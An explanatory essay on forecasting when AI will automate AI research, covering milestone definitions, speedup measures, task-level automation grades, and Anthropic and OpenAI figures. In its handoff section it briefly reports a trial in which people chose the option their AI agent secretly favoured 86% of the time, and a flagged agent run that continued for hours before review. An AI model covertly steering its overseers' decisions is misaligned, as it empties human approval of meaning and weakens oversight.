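# Automation of AI Research as a Series of Thresholds, Not a Single Date

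## The question and the terms it needs

Automation of AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the leading AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones, and that OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Much of the recent progress in these models has come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Companies scaled up this method very quickly from a small base and cannot sustain that pace for long. Anyone forecasting AI over the next few years has to weigh this limit on scaling against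 the growing use of AI in AI research.

In the simplest version of the question, the two-date race, a forecaster picks one date by which AI will have automated AI research and another by which reinforcement learning will have flattened (so that each year of scaling it up adds less capability than the year before), then compares them. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, describes a similar race with a different second event. There the race is between AI that can pay for and contribute to its own improvement and the point at which the field runs short of computing power and human researchers, around 2028 to 2032.

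The order matters because of a possible feedback loop. As researchers make the easier discoveries, the next ones get harder, so maintaining a constant rate of progress requires a growing workforce. If AI does the research, improving AI also improves the workforce. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this loop could overcome the diminishing returns and accelerate progress significantly. If a slowdown came first, models might remain just short of the ability needed to start the loop. 80,000 Hours expects that if nobody has built AI that can contribute to AI research before 2028–2032, the yearly chance of building it will fall substantially.

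Some forecasters do give probabilities for single dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit under 30% for full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%, and admits that the guess is unstable. But passing a threshold does not necessarily accelerate progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether, in the next few years, two years could bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, they raised their estimate, but only to 18%.

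### How companies build a frontier model

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) begins with pretraining. A neural network predicts missing pieces of an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the next prediction slightly better. Engineers collect and filter the data, write the training code and watch the run for crashes. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but reasons unreliably.

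Reinforcement learning comes next. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematical puzzle or a programming task that comes with tests, and writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. If the answer passes the check, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely, and the cycle repeats over many problems. The method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Before 2023 the individual steps were too unreliable, so long chains went wrong and there was little correct work to reinforce. People supply the problems, the graders and the simulated settings, called environments, in which a model can practise. Their job is harder in fields such as business strategy, where nobody can check an answer quickly.

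Models that have gone through this second stage are called reasoning models, and the first of them needed little computing power for it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the stage cost about $1 million for DeepSeek-R1, roughly a fifth of the cost of pretraining its base model. OpenAI used ten times as much computing power on reasoning training for its o3 model as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Growth that fast has to end once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of total training compute, because it can then grow only as fast as the total does. 80,000 Hours estimates that it already takes up more than half. The preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* argues that large scale-ups of the method will soon be impractical.

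Researchers run experiments around both stages. A researcher with an idea for a better data mixture or learning algorithm tries it at small scale, then uses the result to decide whether to run a larger trial. Toner and colleagues divide this work between two roles that overlap in practice. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets and environments. Companies spend heavily on both chips and salaries for these experiments. Final training runs account for only a minority of companies' research compute spending, according to a March 2026 newsletter headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

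The last part is evaluation. Staff test the model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), look for dangerous abilities and failures, and judge how far to trust the scores. Senior people then decide whether to release the model or commit to the next large run.

### Three meanings of automation

AI can take over some of this work without taking over all of it, so people who say that AI research "is automated" may mean quite different things. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the same problem with "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that improves AI. Some writers use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvements, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only for a process that runs without people. METR stopped using it as a technical term and instead asks how strong the feedback is.

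It helps forecasters to distinguish between what AI can do, what a company delegates to it, and how much faster capabilities improve as a result. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the extent of automation from its effects on progress, and warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a useful example because it publishes figures on all three. On ability, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment that tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered, from 0% for the weak supervisor alone to 100% for the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents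 (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment is good evidence that AI can search for a solution once somebody has set the target, but much weaker evidence that it has research taste, the skill of choosing which questions are worth pursuing.

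Delegation depends on authority as well as ability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, splits delegation into execution, review and decision-making.

Execution has been automated the most. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025, more than 80% in May 2026, and more than 90% by November. Review is also being automated. Automated monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Decisions have been automated the least, since people still set the broad direction of research and authorise the consequential steps. Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. By Anthropic's definition, AI leads a task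 when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. The figure is therefore weak evidence that high-level decisions are passing to AI, which is how Pistillo and colleagues interpret it.

In this case, a company's AI writes nearly all the code while people still choose which lines of research to pursue. How much faster the company's models improve as a result is a separate question, and answering it requires two measures.

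Labour speedup is how many times as much work researchers get done with AI as they would without it. Progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research, assuming computing power grows at the same rate either way. This assumption is needed because extra chips would speed up progress even if nobody used AI for research.

The two can differ a lot. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. That is an estimate of labour speedup, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR assessment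 that AI was likely helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This is closer to a progress speedup, though a comparison between two periods may also reflect other changes between them.

Several bottlenecks can limit what extra labour achieves. If researchers write experiments four times as fast but have no more chips to run them on, the queue of experiments grows. Most of the AI researchers whom the research organisation Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of tasks was already waiting for compute. People can also be the constraint. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. These cases illustrate Amdahl's law, the rule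 that the steps left unaccelerated limit the speedup of the whole. METR regards the link from more capable models to faster progress in algorithms as the most uncertain in the whole feedback loop.

### Dates and slopes

The two-date race may mislead in two ways. One is that each "date" may be a long, gradual change. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI climbed for more than a year, and there was no single day on which AI took over the coding. Forecasters mark stages of this change with named milestones, such as the superhuman coder, but the endpoint may also move. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie" model of automation, in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

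Reinforcement learning has its own rate of progress. 80,000 Hours expects any general slowdown to be gradual, and the returns to reinforcement learning are unlikely to fall in every field at once. The method should keep working in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. In fields without quick checks, the evidence so far is that it works "at least a bit". Its returns could therefore flatten for one kind of task but not for another.

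The other difficulty is that the two slopes may affect each other. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. If a shortage of good problems would contribute to flattening the gains from reinforcement learning, then automation delays the flattening. Weaker gains from reinforcement learning would also slow the automation of research, because reinforcement learning is a large part of what made models good at coding. A forecaster who estimates the two dates separately and then compares them misses these effects.

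The winner also does not determine what happens next. In Toner and colleagues' "fizzle" model, AI automates more and more of the research, but capabilities level off because the research yields too little to drive further improvement. And if gains from reinforcement learning flatten, AI progress as a whole need not slow if researchers find another source of gains. By 80,000 Hours' count, they have found one every one or two years.

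A fair reply to the first of these worries is that automation could increase quickly enough to be given a single date. Historians assign a year to events that took months, and a forecaster may do the same if automation goes from half of research tasks to nearly all of them quickly enough. The feedback loop could speed up that increase. Delegation can also increase in jumps, since a company can give AI systems the authority to approve experiments in a single afternoon.

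How steep a rise counts as steep enough depends on where the forecaster puts the threshold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats automation as a share of tasks that rises as AI software improves. In the model, software has to improve by a factor of *e*^(1/*v*) to raise that share from 50% to 73%, where *v* is the "automation velocity". The model puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor ranges from about 4.5 to 67. It also assumes that software was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. If that pace held and computing power stayed fixed, going from 50% to 73% would take between eleven months and a little over two and a half years. METR describes these inputs as basically educated guesses.

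The two percentages fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off near the top. On this curve, climbing from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 times as long as climbing from 50% to 73%. Under the same assumptions, the longer climb takes between four and twelve years, although growing compute and help from AI would shorten it.

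## Choosing the milestones, from automated coding to full automation

When automation increases gradually, a forecaster can date it only by choosing a level of automation and saying how anyone would recognise it. In METR's model, the choice between 73% and 99% of tasks changes the date by years. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, defined a detailed set of such milestones. Its authors and others have since proposed alternatives, some of which measure quite different things.

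### The AI 2027 sequence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines four milestones. A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The speed requirement applies to finishing tasks, so the agents need not write or "think" 30 times as fast as a person. Coding includes implementing experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run. The agents must also match other top coders with complementary skills, so the standard is in effect the best person in each specialism. A companion document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), sets a slightly different bar for the same milestone by comparing the number of agents with the number of research engineers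 instead of all researchers.

A superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for speed and numbers, but does the whole job of the best human AI researcher.

A superintelligent AI researcher has to be vastly better than that. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap between the value of a company's median researcher's work and that of its best researcher on a logarithmic scale, and require the AI to be twice that far above the best. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's would have to be worth 16 times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence applies a similar standard to every cognitive task, with the gap measured among professionals across a whole field instead of within one company. No person works at either level, so comparing an AI with a human would not be enough to confirm either milestone.

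Each milestone also has a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks a company would need without any post-2024 AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI at that milestone. The multiplier is nearly the same as progress speedup, but it covers only better software and allows no significant growth in computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast, but they give it a multiplier of 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and discuss what to try next.

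### Converting human years into calendar time

To estimate the time between two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first ask how long humans alone would take to get from one to the other. They imagine that the company has just built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. The company's staff and hardware are fixed, and it cannot train a new system with more computing power than it used for the last one.

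They consider four cases for the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15% chance that there is no gap because the first system to master coding also has the other research skills. They give 25% to the company needing new training environments that cost no more to run than the old ones, which would take about two years. They give 30% to environments that need much more computing power and 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as a need for methods that learn from less data. Each of these last two cases would take about five years. Combined, the cases give a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a median of four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10.

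The next step is to divide these human-only years by the multiplier, which rises as the company crosses the gap. Suppose the gap is *G* human-only years and the multiplier grows exponentially with progress, from *m*₁ at the start to *m*₂ at the end. Adding up the time for each small step gives:

calendar time = *G* / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁) × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂)

With a gap of four years and a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25, this is 4/1.61 × (0.20 − 0.04), or about 0.4 years. A constant multiplier of 5 would give 0.8 years and a constant 25 would give 0.16. If the multiplier grew exponentially with calendar time instead of with progress, the answer would be about 0.32 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, a little lower than the worked example, partly because 15% of the runs have no gap. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 0.55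 years.

The table applies the same formula to the median for every gap.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median and 80% interval) | Calendar time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of 0 | 0.40 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
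| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

Each gap would take humans far longer than the one before, but the calendar time shrinks because the multipliers grow faster than the gaps. The prediction of accelerating progress therefore depends heavily on multipliers for systems that did not exist when the forecast was published. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge relying substantially on intuitive judgment. With the multipliers held at the values in the table, their 80% interval for the last gap runs from about a day and a half to about 1,700 years of calendar time.

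The way the multiplier rises can matter as much as its end points. *Timelines Forecast* uses a similar method for the period before the superhuman coder, when the multiplier is still close to 1. In December 2025 it reported a bug in its code, which interpolated the whole multiplier instead of only the part above 1. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the correct value is 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error moved the model's median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months. Between multipliers of 5 and 25, the choice hardly matters, since the corrected formula gives 0.41 years instead of 0.40.

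This method already treats automation as gradual. In it, AI speeds up research before the first milestone and between milestones, so even the date of the superhuman coder depends on how much AI helps before then.

### An easier test for coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since adopted a lower bar. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast they both worked on, introduces the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The automated coder is still limited to 5% of the company's computing power, but it no longer has to be 30 times as fast or run in 30 times as many copies. Working alone, it must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this bar as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for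 software engineering.

An AI that did 95% of the coding might still fail this test, because a company without engineers would have nobody to do the rest. An AI could also pass while the company kept every engineer, if people and AI together did better than AI alone. Whether a company lays off engineers is therefore poor evidence of whether its AI has passed.

The date is hard to observe because no company actually faces the choice. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know that a company had reached the milestone, and whether AI could make development 10 or 100 times as fast before the engineers became dispensable. An August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project offers a more measurable sign. In it, Kokotajlo estimates that a company reaches the automated coder milestone when AI makes its coding about 20 times as productive, although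 the project's full model puts the figure at 32.

OpenAI has asked its researchers a question of this kind. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) describes a survey about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The survey shows that researchers value the agents highly, but it cannot settle whether OpenAI has reached the automated coder milestone, which requires giving up every software engineer. A team's headcount includes people who are not software engineers, so someone who answered 40% might be willing to lose all the engineers if they made up 40% of the team. Three months is also short enough for a team to rely on work it has already done.

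The *AI Futures Model* revises the later milestones too. Its superhuman AI researcher must qualify as an automated coder and have research taste as good as that of a project whose researchers were all as skilled as the best one. It may use 1% of the company's computing power for this. The superintelligent AI researcher keeps its name but is now measured in standard deviations in a normal distribution of ability. If the top researcher were three standard deviations above the median, the AI would have to be nine above it. Forecasts of this milestone's date from 2025 and 2026 therefore use different definitions.

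The model also includes top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, an AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of them at once with half of the country's AI computing power, but need not do them all at once. Because this milestone is about general ability, AI could take over AI research well before reaching it. The AI Futures Project says its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough.

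### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has set two less precisely defined goals. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman said he thought it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern' to carry out menial tasks*).

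OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had, by its own measurements, reached the first goal. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can complete clearly specified research assignments under human direction, including assignments that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate and no limit on how much help a person may provide. OpenAI's figures for shorter tasks suggest how much these omissions matter. In October, its agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The September post reports that over half of the successful tasks of that length in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. A system with this record could still fit the definition, which allows for human direction and frequent failure. But an outside forecaster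 could not use the definition to tell whether OpenAI had reached the goal in September, in June or not at all.

The 2028 goal is an "automated AI researcher" that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). A research advance that came from the system's own ideas would be better evidence of reaching this goal than a higher success rate on assigned tasks, which would not be enough.

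Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), a news account of the November report, describes an early attempt to trace ideas in this way. Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are a few people's recollections and do not show what the researchers would have found without Codex, but they are much more direct evidence about the second goal than the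 share of code that AI writes.

Even an automated AI researcher would not be full automation, because OpenAI says it would work under supervision. When OpenAI announced the intern, people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

### Full automation and the authority to decide

Forethought's research on a software intelligence explosion, including Eth and Davidson's paper, starts from full automation, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development. In principle, a company could test for this by taking people out of its research for several months and seeing whether progress continued at the same pace. But a rare task that AI cannot do might never come up during the trial, or it might stop the whole process. METR's model sets its endpoint at 99% automation, so reaching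 it does not require automating the last task.

Pistillo and colleagues use a stricter definition of "handoff", the delegation of AI research to AI agents. They count it as complete only when agents develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. A company whose AI could do all the research might still keep people in charge, and its handoff would then be incomplete.

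Execution covers work such as writing research code, filtering training data and supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning. Review covers monitoring other agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making consists of direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and experiments. Authorisation means approving steps, such as an expensive pretraining run or the release of a model, where a wrong decision would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects.

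Pistillo and colleagues propose separate measures for these functions. To measure review, a company could plant flaws in its agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. To measure direction-setting, it could report how much computing power agents may spend on experiments of their own choosing and the automation level of each kind of task. Company-wide averages are not enough, because AI may already lead every task in one line of research while people take part in most of the company's work. To measure authorisation, the company could list the decisions it reserves for people, then submit deliberately flawed proposals and count those that people reject.

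None of these measures indicates how good the research is. A company could complete the handoff by giving all its work to mediocre agents, even if its progress slowed.

| Milestone | Who defines it | What would show that a company had reached it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Timed trials against its best engineers on its own coding tasks, within 5% of its computing budget | Choice of experiments; actual use |
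| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland | The same trials on whole research projects | Other kinds of work; authority |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland | A lead over the best researcher twice as large as the best one's lead over the median | Any human at that level to compare it with |
| Artificial superintelligence | Kokotajlo and Lifland | A comparable lead in every cognitive task | Physical work |
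| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | AI alone codes as productively as the whole human staff without AI | Research taste; what engineers still add |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project | Ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation | Physical work; the date when AI took over AI research |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Completed assignments that would take a skilled researcher a few days | A required success rate; choice of assignments |
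| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Research advances that came from the system's own ideas | How much supervision it may need |
| Full automation | Forethought | Research keeps its pace after people step out | Permission to work without people |
| Complete handoff | Pistillo and colleagues | AI builds its successor and no person directs, reviews or authorises the work | Quality and speed of the research |

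### Best human or typical employee

The standard of comparison can greatly affect when a milestone counts as reached. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. If the milestone were "more useful than a typical engineer", these researchers would say that OpenAI had already passed it. Their answers are weak evidence about the superhuman coder, which must outperform the best engineers in every specialism. The researchers were also choosing just one extra helper, and a company that prefers AI to one more engineer may still need the engineers it has.

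A forecaster interested in the pace of research cannot simply choose the lower standard, AI that matches the median researcher. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimate that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI of median taste would lose much of what its best people contribute, and it might lack the computing power to make up for the loss by running more experiments. But the higher standard can be met too late to mark full automation, because many AI researchers of ordinary skill might keep the research going without people long before any AI matched the best human.

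### Ability and adoption

The superhuman coder milestone depends on what a company could run, while a completed handoff depends on what it has allowed its agents to do. Either can come first, and adoption can also go backwards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and confined the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59%, while that assigned to other models rose by 17%. Astra was as capable as before, so a forecast of ability would have been unaffected, but a forecast of how much research OpenAI delegates to its best model would have had to allow for the restriction.

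Companies can also hand over work to AI before it is ready. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They regard such delays as temporary, unintended handoffs. Human approval may also be a formality. In 86% of cases in a trial they cite, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured. A company can therefore formally require a person to make every decision while AI effectively makes many of them.

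### Whether the milestones arrive in order

In the AI 2027 sequence, the superhuman coder cannot come after the superhuman AI researcher, partly by definition, since coding is part of a researcher's job. *Timelines Forecast* takes the same approach to the period before the superhuman coder. It starts from an AI that has mastered RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering tasks, and adds one difficulty at a time. The AI must handle longer tasks, then larger codebases, then vague instructions without tests to check the work, then several connected projects. Eventually it must also work quickly and at low cost. Each stage includes everything before it, so their order is fixed, and Lifland and Jurkovic can estimate each gap in months and add them up.

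Real systems can acquire the underlying skills in a different order. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) describes frontier models as "jagged" because they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI's November report shows the same pattern within AI research. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Some coding was therefore among the agents' least reliable work, while a few researchers were already crediting Codex with important ideas.

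Research taste may also be further along than the sequence suggests. The AI Futures Project's August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. However, the testers could verify the answers to the tasks, which probably favours AI. OpenAI's researchers also told the company that its agents still lacked taste and produced low-quality work that needed close review. One of the update's authors took the P-Zero result as a reason to expect the automated coder sooner, because if human-level taste is near, human-level coding probably is too. But taste could also reach the human level first, while a few tasks that are hard to automate keep coding incomplete.

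Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for some of this in 2025 by giving a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. The *AI Futures Model* goes further by tracking coding and research taste separately, so that one can improve faster than the other. But its superhuman AI researcher must still qualify as an automated coder. An AI with better research taste than any human would therefore not reach the milestone until it could also take over the coding, even if its choice of experiments had already sped up research a great deal.

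## Grading AI research task by task

AI can match experts in one part of research and fail in another, so measuring how far automation has gone requires a list of the parts and a grade for each. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, offers a first version of such a list. It is modelled on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to estimate how AI might affect jobs. O*NET itself is too coarse for AI research. Its nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

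Without such a list, forecasters have extrapolated things that are easier to measure. Some project when computing power will reach a level that seems sufficient for an automated researcher. Others extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its benchmark tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear test of success. A task list helps a forecaster see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

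### Sixty tasks in six categories

Epoch AI drew up the list from existing literature and brainstorming. Its six categories follow the research cycle. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. "Design" covers research ideas and engineering specifications, and "Build" covers code and datasets. "Run" includes training runs, evaluations, hardware and the systems that serve models to users. "Analyze" covers experimental results and model behaviour, and "Communicate" covers findings, feedback and status reports.

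Each category is divided into subcategories, which together contain more than sixty tasks. "Run", for example, has one subcategory for watching and repairing training runs, another for keeping large clusters of chips working, and a third for keeping the models that customers use stable and fast.

Epoch AI lists two parts of a task separately if AI might plausibly take them over at very different times. It also divides work that needs research taste more finely than other work, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it. Deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe is one such task. The three researchers considered arranging the list by stage of training instead, but a task such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared under several stages.

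Pistillo and colleagues point out that the list includes decisions about which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, but not safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. Epoch AI warns that a list of what people do now may not describe what AI will do. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise what they have learned, but AI systems might pass on results in other ways. Future systems might even make progress in ways that barely resemble current research, in which case the grades would not capture the most important changes.

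### The automation levels

Epoch AI gives each task an automation level from 0 to 5. The table defines the levels and uses the task of watching a training run to illustrate each one.

| Level | Division of work | An example: watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the charts and logs alone |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work itself does not change | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
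| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the steering and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots unusual readings, and the engineer checks it and interprets the plot |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI searches the logs and drafts a repair, and the engineer decides whether to apply it and restart |
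| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to keep the run healthy overnight, follows its reports and approves its repairs |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI finds and repairs faults throughout the run without the engineer |

The scale describes who does the work, so a high level does not guarantee good results. A careless company could let AI lead a task that the AI does badly. The steps are also unequal. Moving from level 2 to level 3 changes who produces most of the work, while moving from level 4 to level 5 removes the last regular check on it. Averaging the levels can therefore mislead. One task at level 5 and another at level 1 have the same average as two tasks at level 3, but part of the research can run without people only in the first case.

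Epoch AI's own grades from June 2026 are three of its researchers' judgments about what AI systems could automate at the time. The researchers call the ratings quite subjective and hope others will find better ways to assign them, such as companies' internal benchmarks. Within three months, Anthropic had applied the scale to records of its own work.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published the results in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026). A Chinese news account, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.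 A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

The 26% of work that Anthropic says Claude "leads" is the share at level 4 in August 2026. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. Less than 10% was therefore at level 2 or below, and at least 64% was at level 3, where AI does large parts under close direction. That is more than twice the share that Claude led.

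Anthropic may also require more for level 5 than Epoch AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would identify a problem, plan a response, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Epoch AI's definition allows a little human involvement and applies to single tasks, many of which do not involve finding a problem or deploying anything. A task with an occasional human check could get a 5 from Epoch AI and a 4 from Anthropic, so the absence of level 5 work at Anthropic is weaker evidence than it appears.

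The main weakness of the index is that Claude graded Claude's work. The investigating model doesn't grade its own report, but the grader is also a Claude model and may make the same mistakes. If both tend to miss the informal corrections that people make in conversation, both will count some collaboration as leadership. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. As a simple check, people who do the work could grade a random sample of the 378 detailed headings without seeing Claude's grades.

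The sample may also distort the trend. It comes from July 2026, so it would miss tasks that staff had stopped doing by then, including those that AI had made unnecessary. It would also include tasks that exist only because of AI, such as supervising agents, which nobody would have recorded a few years earlier.

Even if every grade is right, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months does not mean that Claude's abilities suddenly jumped, because the share of tasks above a threshold can climb steeply while ability improves steadily. Suppose task difficulty follows a bell curve and AI moves along it at a constant rate. To go from leading 1% of tasks to leading 26%, AI must advance about 1.7 standard deviations. A second advance of the same size would bring it to 85%. Most of the change would then happen within a year, which supports forecasting a single date for automation. But nobody has shown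 that the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve. If the hardest tasks form a separate cluster, the share could level off well before 85%, and people would still be supervising all the work at level 4.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of tasks but measures how often its agents succeed at the work researchers give them. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results vary much more widely by type of task. The figures in the table come from OpenAI and a Russian account of its report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

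| Type of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

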